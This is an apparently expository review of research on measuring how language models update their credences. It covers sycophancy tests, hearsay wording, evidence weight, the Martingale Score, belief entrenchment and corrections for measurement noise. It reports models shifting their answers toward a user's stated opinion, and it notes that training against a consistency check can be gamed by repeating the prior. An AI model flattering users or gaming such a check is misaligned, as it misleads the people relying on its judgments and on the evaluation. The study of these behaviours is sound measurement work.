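Atwell and colleagues used the four-question procedure to study what happens when someone voices an opinion. They asked six chat models, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for percentages on three tasks: predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. The country was the evidence for the last task, and a GPT-5 model wrote the evidence for the other two. Two annotators checked 100 examples of the written evidence and rated 77% of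 it as high quality for conversations and 92% for morality.

Even without any opinion in the prompt, the stated posteriors were far from the implied ones. The root mean squared error ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Some of this error came from the readout. When the researchers instead asked how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true, the error rose for five of the six models and more than doubled for GPT-4o mini, to 0.42.

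To isolate sycophancy, Atwell and colleagues asked for the posterior under three conditions. The neutral prompt contained only the evidence. The third-party prompt added that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and the user prompt replaced that person with "I". Someone's opinion can be a reason to change one's mind, but it shouldn't be a stronger reason just because that person is the one asking. The measure of sycophancy is therefore the shift in the posterior from the third-party to the user condition.

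With a single direct question, changing the speaker to "I" moved every model towards the user's opinion. The smallest shift was 0.07 in log odds for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to raise a credence of 50% to about 52%. The largest was 1.16 for the smallest Llama model, which would raise 50% to 76%.

GPT-4o mini's credences rose by 0.40 between the neutral and user prompts, but 0.32 of that rise also appeared in the third-party condition, where a stranger held the opinion. Without that condition, a study would have counted the whole rise as sycophancy. The control isn't perfect, since a user might know more about the situation than a stranger. Atwell and colleagues also note that quoting one person's view, with nobody disagreeing, may hint at what the user thinks.

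Atwell and colleagues then asked whether sycophancy made the models less Bayesian. Error rose for some models and fell for others. It rose consistently when the neutral posterior was above the implied one, and usually fell when it was below. They call the improvement a "compensatory distortion", in which social pressure happens to push a model that updates too little closer to the right answer.

Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If the implied posterior is 0.46, pushing the model's answer up from 0.60 increases the error, while pushing it up from 0.35 to 0.45 reduces the error. A lower error therefore doesn't show better reasoning, because two faults can cancel each other out.

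The implied posterior also leaves out the opinion. If the model assigns a 60% probability to the user predicting a recession when one is coming, and 40% when one isn't, then a prediction of recession has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Including it raises the implied posterior from 0.46 to 0.56, provided the prediction is independent of the unemployment figures given the outcome. Atwell and colleagues keep the target at the equivalent of 0.46 in all three conditions, so their error score penalises a model for giving an informed opinion its proper weight. Their comparison between third party and user doesn't have this problem.

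### "Someone said that"

Rewording evidence can change its strength even when no opinion is involved. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang introduced the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The study used 240 everyday scenes, each with a conclusion, one sentence that supported it and one that weakened it. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a nearby water festival makes rain less likely.

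The measure was how far the credence moved in the correct direction, averaged over the supporting and the weakening sentence. Both updates start from the same prior, so the prior cancels, leaving half the difference between the two posteriors. Noise in the prior therefore can't affect the measure.

When the prompt presented the sentence as something learned, credences moved the right way in all 15 model set-ups, by an average of 16 to 29 points depending on the set-up. The hearsay wording reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the set-ups, but did not clearly reduce it for GPT-OSS-120B or a small Qwen3.5 model.

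Bayes' rule requires a smaller update on a fallible report that unemployment has risen than on the fact itself. Suppose people report rising unemployment 90% of the time when it has risen and 20% of the time when it hasn't. The chance of hearing such a report is then 0.76 if a recession is coming and 0.48 if not, so the likelihood ratio drops from 2 to about 1.6 and the implied posterior falls from 0.46 to 0.40. Researchers therefore have to ask for the likelihood of the report, in the words the model will read, not the likelihood of the reported fact.

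Jhang also found that the hearsay wording produced more updates in the wrong direction in the seven set-ups that ran locally or through command-line tools. Discounting can't explain this increase, because an unreliable report should move a credence less but shouldn't reverse the direction unless the listener thinks the speaker tends to say the opposite of the truth. Errors in the direction labels can't explain it either, because both wordings used the same sentences. The dataset gives only directions, so it can't show whether the discounts were the right size.

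### Equal credences with different weight

Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty may both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If the next toss is heads, they should react differently. Starting from the assumption that every bias of the coin is equally likely, the probability of another head after k heads in n tosses is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Another head moves the first observer from 50% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but moves the second only from 50% to about 51%, a ratio of about 1.05. A researcher who runs the Bayes check must therefore give the model the same background information when asking for the likelihoods as when asking for the prior. Likelihoods from another conversation may be wrong even if the model gave the same prior there.

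Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. To test whether models keep track of this difference, they gave nine open models (8 to 397 billion parameters) either a full record of coin tosses or a summary of the counts. They then added the same new tosses and measured how far the prediction moved.

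To calculate the weight, they fitted a line that predicts the new estimate from the share of heads in the old evidence and the share in the new:

weight = number of new tosses × (effect of old share / effect of new share)

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the effects of the old and new tosses are 64/82 and 16/82. Their ratio is 4, so the weight of the old tosses is 16 × 4 = 64. If a model's effects are 0.50 and 0.40, the weight is only 20, which means the model gives the old tosses too little weight. A readout that compresses all probabilities towards the middle shrinks both effects by the same factor, so the weight doesn't change.

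A record of 64 tosses and its summary contain the same evidence, so they should both have a weight of 64. The table gives the measured weights for five of the larger models. The two questions were how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses and how likely heads was on the next toss.

| Model | Expected heads: record | Expected heads: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
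| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across the nine models, the weights ranged from 20 to 53 for records and from 9 to 151 for summaries. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The differences persisted when Li and colleagues compared only cases where the record and the summary had led to nearly the same estimate. After 16 new tosses, the estimates moved apart in five of the six models they tested this way.

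Reasoning largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Li and colleagues conclude that the models don't store how much evidence supports a belief, but re-estimate it from the text in their context.

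Among closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the record and its summary a weight near 64, although Li and colleagues can't tell whether hidden calculation produced this. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55 to 73% of the weight of its record. These results all come from coin tosses, where the right weight is known exactly. For a recession forecast, nobody knows how many observations the prior should count for, but a researcher can still present the same background in full and as a summary and check whether new evidence moves the two credences equally.

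### Training a model to pass

Because the Bayes check needs no correct answers, it can also supply a training signal. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model in two ways. In BayesSFT, they picked the 200 neutral posteriors from each task that came closest to the implied values, and trained the model to give those answers in the neutral, third-party and user conditions. In BayesDPO, they showed the model pairs of candidate posteriors and rewarded the one nearer to the implied value. (They also tried recalibrating priors against known outcomes, without any training.)

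Both kinds of training significantly reduced the error. With a single direct question, the extra shift towards the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds after BayesSFT and to 0.41 after BayesDPO. But BayesSFT also raised the model's response to a third party's opinion from about zero to 0.66. The total effect of the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78, and it rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when five answers were averaged. After BayesSFT, the model distinguished less between the user and a third party, but both of their opinions still influenced it.

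Such training makes the check less informative. Without it, four numbers from separate conversations would be unlikely to agree unless a common belief had produced them, but after training they may agree only because the researchers rewarded agreement.

Errors in the model's stated probabilities also carry over into the training target. If the likelihood of 0.40 in the recession example is wrong and the posterior of 0.60 is right, the reward trains the model to answer 0.46. A model could also get a perfect score by rating all evidence as equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, then repeating its prior as the posterior. Dragonevskiy's training against guaranteed betting profits drove some credences to 50%, which shows that this kind of shortcut is a practical risk. Kim and colleagues reduced drift by training on a different consistency score and report no loss of accuracy on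 multiple-choice questions, so consistency training doesn't always reduce accuracy, but showing this requires a test with known answers.

Training can instead use targets from outside the model. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes using supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to make probabilistic updates. Atwell and colleagues cite work in which the training examples came from an optimal Bayesian model, and the benefits appeared to extend beyond the training task. With outside targets, a model can't increase its reward by adjusting its own likelihoods, and the internal check remains usable on topics and question formats left out of training.

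## Testing whether the prior predicts the update

The Bayes check requires likelihoods, which a model can't sensibly give for its own reasoning. A test based on the martingale property needs only priors and posteriors. Under this property, a rational agent's expected posterior equals its prior, so someone who knows only the prior should be unable to predict whether the credence will rise or fall on average.

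### Why the expected update is zero

In the recession example, the model's prior was 0.30 and its likelihoods for rising unemployment were 0.80 and 0.40. Before it receives the figures, it should therefore assign such a rise a probability of 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70, or 0.52.

If unemployment rises, Bayes' rule takes the credence up to 0.24 / 0.52, or 0.46. If it doesn't, the credence drops to 0.06 / 0.48, or 0.125. Weighting each posterior by its probability gives back the prior:

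0.52 × (0.24 / 0.52) + 0.48 × (0.06 / 0.48) = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

Any other numbers would give the same result, because the weights cancel the denominators and leave the probability of a recession with rising unemployment plus the probability of a recession without it.

A researcher sees only one of the two updates. A 16-point rise in credence could be half of a balanced pair, or the model might raise its credence whatever it reads. Repeating the question doesn't help, because every run has the same outcome, a rise in unemployment. The same problem arises when the model updates by reasoning. If its first answer overlooked an important consideration, the model may find it in every new chain of reasoning and correctly move its credence in the same direction each time.

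Among claims that started with the same credence, the rises and falls in credence should cancel out over many questions. This also assumes that the priors are calibrated, because which evidence turns up depends on the facts, not on the model's expectations.

### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues turned the property into a single number. They fitted a straight line to many pairs of priors and updates:

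update = intercept + slope × prior + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, which equals the covariance of priors and updates divided by the variance of the priors. Suppose four claims have priors of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and their updates are −0.05, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.05. The slope is 0.16, so a prior 10 points higher goes with an update 1.6 points higher on average.

He and colleagues call a positive slope belief entrenchment. In the example, the model's low credences fell and its high ones rose, so it became more confident in the views it already leaned towards. A negative slope usually means that credences moved towards the middle, as they would if the model's reasoning undermined its initial judgments. Random error in the priors also produces a negative slope.

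The slope alone doesn't show which way the credences moved. With an intercept of −0.10 and a slope of 0.10, a claim at 20% falls 8 points and a claim at 80% falls 2. The slope is positive, yet the 80% claim moved towards the middle. Entrenchment in the ordinary sense also requires the line to cross zero near 50%, so researchers should report the intercept as well.

A zero slope is necessary for rational updating but not sufficient. A model that ignores its own argument and repeats its prior has a slope of zero, and so does a model that moves 20 points up or down on a coin toss, on average. The slope can also be zero when the prior predicts the update. If priors of 20% and 80% rise by 10 points while priors of 50% fall by 10, the updates are predictable, but the best straight line is flat. Plotting the average update for each band of priors would reveal the curve.

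Estimating the slope precisely takes many questions. If the standard deviation is 15 points for updates and 25 points for priors, the standard error from 100 independent questions is 0.15 / (0.25 × √100), or 0.06. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.04 would need nearly 1,800 questions.

### He and colleagues' experiment

He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. They chose three kinds of question:

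- **Forecasting:** questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket.
- **Contested opinions:** posts from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state a view and invite others to argue against it.
- **Paper review:** submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model had to decide whether to accept each paper after reading the abstract, the reviews and the replies to them.

The model either worked through the question step by step (chain of thought) or argued against a copy of itself (debate). GPT-4o served as the judge and gave a credence after each step.

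He et al. also tested each model under three conditions: no system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the question), a critical-thinking prompt that told the model to consider that it might be wrong, and a "prior-conforming" prompt that told it to give only arguments for its existing belief and never hint at the opposite view. They included the last prompt to see how the score responds when entrenchment is deliberate.

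With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. He et al. report average slopes of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for contested opinions and 0.086 for paper review. The pattern was weaker in debate, where 41 of 54 slopes were positive and only 15 of those were statistically significant.

The next table gives averages calculated from the published slopes, six models to each chain-of-thought figure.

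| Questions | Chain of thought, no prompt | Chain of thought, critical thinking | Chain of thought, prior-conforming | Debate, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Contested opinions | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Paper review | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

### Whether the score responds to entrenchment

A measure of entrenchment should rise sharply when a prompt tells the model to entrench itself. It doubled in forecasting, from 0.03 to 0.06, but hardly changed for contested opinions and fell to zero for paper review. All three negative chain-of-thought slopes came from the prior-conforming prompt in paper review. DeepSeek V3's slope there, −0.149, was the largest chain-of-thought slope in absolute value.

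Across all the experiments, He and colleagues report an average score of 0.082 with the prior-conforming prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt. The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.014 to 0.018 on either side of these averages, so they largely overlap. He and colleagues take the similarity as evidence that entrenchment occurs even when nobody asks for it. The figures could equally mean that the score responds poorly to entrenchment. A regression on the individual updates supports the first reading, as it found a much stronger tendency under the prior-conforming prompt.

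Dropping the minus signs also affects the averages. The reported 0.086 for paper review matches the average of the slopes' absolute values, but the average with signs is 0.057. Across all three kinds of question, the signed chain-of-thought slopes average 0.057 for the prior-conforming prompt and 0.072 for no prompt, which reverses the expected order.

Debate also had mixed results. It reduced entrenchment overall in the regression, but in paper review its slopes were mostly higher than those for chain of thought.

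### The link with accuracy

He et al. validated the score by comparing it with the Brier score. They treated each combination of model, prompt and reasoning method as one data point, based on more than 100 questions. In forecasting, combinations with steeper slopes had worse (higher) Brier scores, even after controlling for the model, the prompt and other factors. For chain of thought, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score just below 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score worse than that.

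They describe this as a causal effect, but a correlation across set-ups can't establish one. Entrenchment alone should raise the Brier score only slightly. If a claim has an 80% chance of coming true and reasoning pushes the credence from 80% to 86%, the expected score rises by 0.06², or less than 0.004. The reasoning in set-ups with steep slopes may also have been bad in other ways. Across the whole study, updates moved slightly towards the right answer more often than away from it, so reasoning still helped a little despite entrenchment.

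For paper review, He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show a link between the Martingale Score and accuracy. They attribute this to the answer key, because conference decisions are unreliable. Contested opinions have no answer key. The evidence that the score tracks accuracy therefore comes from forecasting, where outcomes are available anyway. The score is most useful for questions on which nobody has been able to validate it.

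### Slopes per step

Each slope describes one step of reasoning, but He and colleagues point out that the effect can build up over a chain. If the line crosses zero at 50%, each step increases a credence's distance from 50% by a fraction equal to the slope. A credence of 80% would then reach 86% after five steps at the forecasting average of 0.037, or 99% after five steps at 0.103.

Models that divide the same argument into more steps will get lower scores. Two steps with a slope of 0.10 increase the distance by about 21%, and ten steps with a slope of 0.02 increase it by about 22%. DeepSeek R1 had significantly less entrenchment per step than the other models, but that comparison is fair only if its steps were about as long as theirs. Comparing a turn in a debate with a paragraph in a chain of thought requires the same caution.

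Steps from one question are not independent observations either. They share a topic and an argument, and the judge filled in all their credences in a single reply. If the judge puts one credence too high, the update before it is too large and the update after it is too small. This violates an ordinary significance test's assumption that errors are independent.

In one part of the study, each problem had on average about 6.5 judged credences, which gives five to six updates. If the errors within a problem correlated at 0.5 and the priors changed little from step to step, the true standard error would be about 1.8 times the usual estimate. Some of the smaller slopes that He and colleagues mark as significant might then no longer be significant. Chance is less likely to explain why 51 of the 54 slopes were positive, although those set-ups shared questions and a judge.

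Both problems disappear if the researcher uses one update per question, from before the reasoning to after it. Researchers who want to keep the steps can calculate standard errors that allow for correlation within each question.

### When the model rates itself

The judge, GPT-4o, received a list of steps that began with a blank entry, where it had to give its credence before reading any of the reasoning. The prior in the first update was therefore GPT-4o's own credence, even when it was judging DeepSeek or Llama. This may explain the odd results in paper review. If a model leans towards rejecting a paper and the judge leans towards accepting it, a one-sided argument for rejection pushes the judge away from its own prior, which lowers the slope.

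If the model under test reports its own prior and posterior, the slope no longer depends on the judge's opinions or on how easily arguments persuade the judge. To track the credence step by step, the researcher can copy the unfinished reasoning into a new conversation after each step and ask for the credence there, so that the question doesn't interrupt the original chain.

The known faults of self-report also distort the slope. It moves towards zero if the model copies its first number, and it tends to be too low if stated percentages cluster near 100%. A slope near zero is weak evidence that a model is free of entrenchment. A positive slope is stronger evidence of entrenchment, unless reasoning makes the readout more extreme, as it did with token probabilities in the retail study by Kraisingkorn and colleagues.

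The judge's slope and the model's own slope also measure different things. If the judge's slope is 0.10 and the model's is zero, the reasoning would make a reader more certain but has not changed the credence the model reports.

### Reasoning without new evidence

All the updates in the experiment came from reasoning. Even in paper review, the model had the abstract and the reviews before it began reasoning, and He and colleagues left the search for outside evidence to future work.

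An ideal reasoner would have had nothing left to work out, so it would not have changed its belief and its slope would be zero. Any change departs from that ideal, but the Martingale Score measures only whether the direction of the change is predictable.

Applying the score to reasoning thus assumes a limited reasoner, for which working something out is like receiving evidence. It can't know in advance what it will find, but its first answer should already account for what it finds on average. If claims it first rates at 80% end up at 86% on average after reasoning, it could rate them at 86% from the start.

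This is a demanding standard for a chatbot that can't see its updates from past conversations, because it could learn its own habits only through training. The slope also doesn't show whether the error is in the first answer or in the reasoning. If 86% of those claims come true, the reasoning corrected an underconfident first answer, and it would be a mistake to call that entrenchment.

### Belief movement and uncertainty reduction

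The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived another test from the martingale property. It suits credences that change several times. They define two quantities for a credence p:

movement = sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a Bayesian, the expected movement in beliefs over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. A person's beliefs have moved too much if they keep changing without becoming more certain, and too little if they become very certain with hardly any changes.

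Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who wants to know whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. Her initial credence is 0.25, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, her credence drops to 0, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If it is heads, her credence rises to 0.50 and then goes to either 0 or 1, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty that the two tosses removed.

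In the interest-rate example, the credence rose from 0.60 to 0.75. The movement is 0.0225, and the uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.1875, a reduction of 0.0525. The movement is therefore 0.03 less than the reduction in uncertainty. A single shortfall like this doesn't show a problem with the updating, but an average shortfall over many updates would. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes about 130 updates of about 15 points each.

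For a single update, their statistic is closely related to the Martingale Score:

movement − uncertainty reduction = −2 × (prior − 0.5) × update

If the updates average zero, the mean of this expression is −2 × slope × variance of the priors. For example, a Martingale Score of 0.10 with a prior variance of 0.0625 means movement falls short by 0.0125 per update. Under this condition, entrenchment and too little movement are the same result expressed in different units. Augenblick and Rabin show that confirmation bias, modeled as giving the prior too much weight, leads to too little movement after a single piece of evidence.

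The formula also shows that the test can't detect predictable updates from a prior of 0.50, because the right-hand side is then zero whatever the update. A model that starts every contested question at 50% and always argues its way to 75% would pass. The Martingale Score can't detect this either, because identical priors have no variance and the slope is undefined. The average update does reveal the pattern, because it is 25 percentage points in one direction.

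Adding the outcome as a final credence of 0 or 1 makes the test stricter. For example, a model might start at 50%, move to 30% or 70% based on a coin toss, and then learn the outcome of an event that really had a 50% chance. The coin toss contributes a movement of 0.04 and the final jump an average of 0.29. The total of 0.33 exceeds the initial uncertainty of 0.25, so the test detects moves that the slope would miss, but it requires outcomes.

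With a long enough series of credences, the test can reject Bayesian updating even from a single question. If a Bayesian starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, the total movement will exceed 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Each 20-point swing adds only 0.04, so it takes more than 50 of them to reach that limit.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. This is the opposite of the entrenchment that He and colleagues found in models. The settings differ greatly, though, since the people were following the news over months. Random error in the reported credences also inflates movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the error would have to be implausibly large to account for the whole 20%.

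### Evidence that the model generates itself

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoided the problem of seeing only one of the possible updates by letting the model generate the next examples itself. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. With their method, a researcher can sample as many continuations of one prompt as the test needs. Calibration doesn't matter because the average is over the model's own predictions.

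Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results. A model could predict the 51st patient's result directly, or first make up results for other patients and then predict the 51st. Made-up results contain no new information about the drug, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction. If they do, the model has created knowledge from nothing, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

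One check tests whether the average of the generated values drifts as the sequence gets longer. Another tests whether later changes correlate with earlier values, much as the Martingale Score does. Both compare the result with the range that a simulated Bayesian model produced from the same data.

The models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the simplest test, they were given 50 results from a biased coin and continued the sequence. Most stayed within the Bayesian range over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more left it over 100 tosses. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

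If the order of the data doesn't matter, every Bayesian model has the martingale property, so a model that fails the test is not Bayesian under any prior, but passing proves much less. Falck and colleagues also warn against making the sequences too long. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step will do so in 22% of sequences of 25 steps and 63% of sequences of 100. For that reason they kept the sequences fairly short and removed outliers.

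They also checked whether a model's uncertainty shrinks as it should with more data. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few examples.

### What is known about newer models

The 2026 study of repeated answers by Kim and colleagues followed up the work of Falck's team, but a list of answers doesn't show whether a prior predicts the update after a page of argument. Kim and colleagues report preliminary signs that whole solutions, including the reasoning, also stabilize over repeated attempts. Both studies used models that are now old.

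Of the models He and colleagues tested, DeepSeek R1 is probably the best guide to current ones, because its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length. Its nine chain-of-thought slopes were all positive and averaged 0.048, compared with 0.069 for the other five models. One model is weak evidence for a general claim, and He and colleagues say they have not studied this type of reasoning systematically. Their experiment cost about $1,500 in model calls, so a researcher who needs the slope for a newer model can afford to measure it.

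## Separating real updates from measurement error

A model can become more entrenched as it reasons and still get a negative Martingale Score, because random error in the prior lowers the score. In an invented example, a set of claims has an average credence of 50% and the readout has a reliability of 0.80. If a researcher asks again, in new conversations, about the claims the model first rated at 90%, the answers will average only 82%, even though the model's beliefs haven't changed. Some of the first answers were too high by chance, and the new answers have their own random errors. This effect, called regression to the mean, also raises the average for claims first rated at 10% to 18%.

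Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. In many trials, blood pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients who started with very high pressure. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) report in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that this pattern disappeared under an apparently more suitable analysis.

### Why noise lowers the slope

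The measured prior is the predictor in the regression and is also subtracted to calculate the update. If a reading of the prior is 5 points too high, the update is therefore 5 points too low. Errors like this create a negative relation between the measured prior and the update, so even a program that printed random percentages would have a slope of −1.

If the errors in the prior and posterior are independent, the slope that a researcher should expect to observe is

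observed slope = (reliability × true slope) − (1 − reliability)

Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, give this formula in a slightly different form. To see where it comes from, suppose the true priors have a variance of 0.04, the noise has a variance of 0.01 and the true slope is 0.07. These numbers are invented, but 0.07 is close to the average that He and colleagues found for chain of thought. The true priors add 0.07 × 0.04 = 0.0028 to the covariance between priors and updates, and the noise subtracts 0.01. Dividing the total of −0.0072 by the measured variance of 0.05 gives a slope of −0.144. A researcher would conclude that reasoning pulled the model's credences towards the middle, when it pushed them apart.

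Averaging five independent readings of each prior cuts the noise variance to 0.002 and raises the observed slope to about +0.02. This has the right sign but is less than a third of the true slope, and reaching 0.06 would take about 27 readings per prior. Averaging the posterior makes the slope more precise but doesn't reduce the bias, so extra readings are most useful for the prior.

A slope of zero is therefore the wrong benchmark for a noisy readout. With a reliability of 0.80, a perfectly rational model should have an observed slope of −0.20. He and colleagues prove that a rational agent's score averages zero, but their proof treats the prior as known without error. Independent noise can't explain why most of their slopes were positive, since it would have lowered them. But it could explain differences between models. If one model's readout were less reliable by 0.02, independent errors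 would lower its slope by about 0.02, which is the gap between DeepSeek R1 and the average of the other models.

The movement test by Augenblick and Rabin has the same weakness. They calculate that independent noise adds twice its variance to the expected difference between movement and uncertainty reduction. In the invented case that is 0.02 per update, while the entrenchment subtracts only 0.0056, so the test would show too much movement in a model that has too little. Augenblick and Rabin add that large random swings may matter in themselves, because a person whose actual belief fluctuates at random, and not just the report of it, isn't a Bayesian. The same question arises for a model whose credence depends on which chain of reasoning it writes, since either its belief or only its report could be fluctuating.

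### When the prior and posterior share an error

Errors are often not independent. If a model reads an ambiguous question in a way that makes the event more likely, both its prior and its posterior will be too high. The same thing happens if a judge lets its own opinion affect every credence it assigns in one reply. The shared part of the error cancels out of the update, which adds a positive term to the formula:

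observed slope = (reliability × true slope) − (1 − reliability) × (1 − error correlation)

This version assumes that the errors in the prior and posterior have the same variance. In the invented case, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors changes the slope from −0.144 to −0.044. If the error is fully shared, the slope is 0.056, which is slightly too low but has the right sign.

A shared error that grows between the two readings can also make it look as if there is entrenchment when there is none. Suppose a judge's opinion shifts its first credence by 4 points and its last by 6, because the judge becomes surer of that opinion as it reads. With the same variances as before and a true slope of zero, an error that grows by half would produce a slope of +0.10. He and colleagues' judge rated every step in one reply, so their slopes could contain this kind of error, but their published results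 don't show whether they do.

### When only the scale changes

Suppose a model's beliefs don't move, but it gives more extreme numbers after reasoning. A credence of 60% becomes 62%, 80% becomes 86% and 20% becomes 14%, so every answer is 1.2 times as far from 50% as before. Without any noise, the slope is +0.20, higher than any chain-of-thought slope that He and colleagues found. A factor of only 1.07 would produce a slope of +0.07.

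The retail study by Kraisingkorn and colleagues suggests that this can happen. Taking more readings doesn't remove the stretch, because it is the same every time. Noise can also hide the stretch. In the invented example, the slope is −0.04 when reliability is 0.80. That looks like a small move towards the middle, but it is well above the −0.20 that noise alone would produce.

### Corrections from medical statistics

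The simplest correction, proposed by Blomqvist in 1977, solves the formula for the true slope. If k is the share of the prior's measured variance that is noise, then

true slope = (observed slope + k) / (1 − k)

In the invented case, (−0.144 + 0.20) / 0.80 gives 0.07. The result depends heavily on the reliability, k. Using 0.85 would give 0.01, and using 0.75 would give 0.14. The correction therefore needs a good repeatability study on the same questions. It also assumes that the errors in the prior and posterior are independent. If they share their error completely, the observed value is 0.056, and Blomqvist's formula turns it into 0.32.

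The two medical papers differ on how useful this correction is. Chiolero and colleagues simulated the body mass index of 500 children 1,000 times, and Blomqvist's method was right on average whenever they used the correct noise variance. Fontanari and Santos simulated samples of 100 people and found that the corrected slope had about twice the variance of the uncorrected one, so a single corrected estimate could be further from the truth than an uncorrected one. They recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and testing whether it differs from reliability minus 1.

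That advice suits a biologist who has 30 lizards and can't easily measure them again. In one such study of heat tolerance, Fontanari and Santos found a 95% confidence interval for the slope of −1.255 to −0.415. These data are compatible with no real effect only if the reliability is 0.585 or less. The case for correcting is stronger for language models, because questions and repeat readings are easy to collect. Also, the uncorrected slope did best in Fontanari and Santos's simulations when the true slope was near −1, whereas the published slopes for language models are close to zero.

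Oldham's 1962 method relates the update to the average of the prior and posterior instead of to the prior. If both readings have the same amount of independent noise, the errors cancel out of the covariance. Chiolero and colleagues object that this measures how change relates to the midpoint, not to the starting value.

*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery after a stroke, points out that Oldham's correlation is zero only if the measurements before and after have equal variance. This objection is decisive for credences, because a rational model's credences spread out as evidence arrives. Its updates are unrelated to its priors and add to their variance. If its true priors have a variance of 0.04 and its updates have a standard deviation of 15 points, then with the same noise as before, Oldham's method gives a slope of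 about +0.22 and would therefore label a perfect Bayesian as entrenched.

Comparing the two variances directly fails for the same reason. Chiolero and colleagues, who cite a 2007 review by Tu and Gilthorpe for this method, warn that if people change by different amounts, the variance can grow even when change is unrelated to baseline.

With more than two measurements, they prefer a model that uses all the readings to estimate each person's true starting value and rate of change. Their version assumes that each person changes at a constant rate. A chain of reasoning in which one decisive argument moves the credence by 30 percentage points would violate that assumption.

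### Asking for the prior twice

A better method for language models is to take two readings of the prior, A and B, in separate conversations. The researcher calculates the update as the posterior minus A, then uses B as an instrument, a variable that is related to the true prior but not to the error in A:

slope = covariance of the update with B / covariance of A with B

In the invented case, the error in A still lowers the update, but it is unrelated to B, so the covariance of the update with B is 0.0028. The covariance of A with B is 0.04, the variance of the true priors. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives 0.07, without a separate estimate of reliability. Regressing the update on B, which Chiolero and colleagues call the repeated measurement method, would give 0.056, because noise in B flattens the regression line. The researcher can also swap the roles of A and B and average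 the two ratios.

*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), a labour economics study, used a similar method on scores that two language models, Haiku and Sonnet, gave to occupations. Using each model's score as an instrument for the other's raised the main coefficient from 0.080 to 0.100. The estimated reliability of 0.88 implied a rise only to 0.091, so the two corrections agree only roughly. The method assumes that the two models' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models from the same developer and also for two readings from one model.

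The next table shows what happens in the invented case if certain readings share an error that accounts for half their noise variance.

| Readings that share half their noise variance | Estimated slope (true slope 0.07) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| A and the posterior | 0.07 |
| A and B | −0.05 |
| B and the posterior | 0.20 |
| A, B and the posterior | 0.06 |

A researcher who uses one wording for both priors and another for the posterior could get −0.05. It is much safer to use the same wording for all three readings or a different wording for each. An error shared only by A and the posterior does no harm, so the method also helps if A was still in the context window when the model gave its posterior, provided that B came from a separate conversation. But if the model adjusts its posterior to stay close to A, the updates will be too small.

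The instrument can't remove a change of scale. If beliefs stay the same and answers stretch by 1.2, it returns 0.20.

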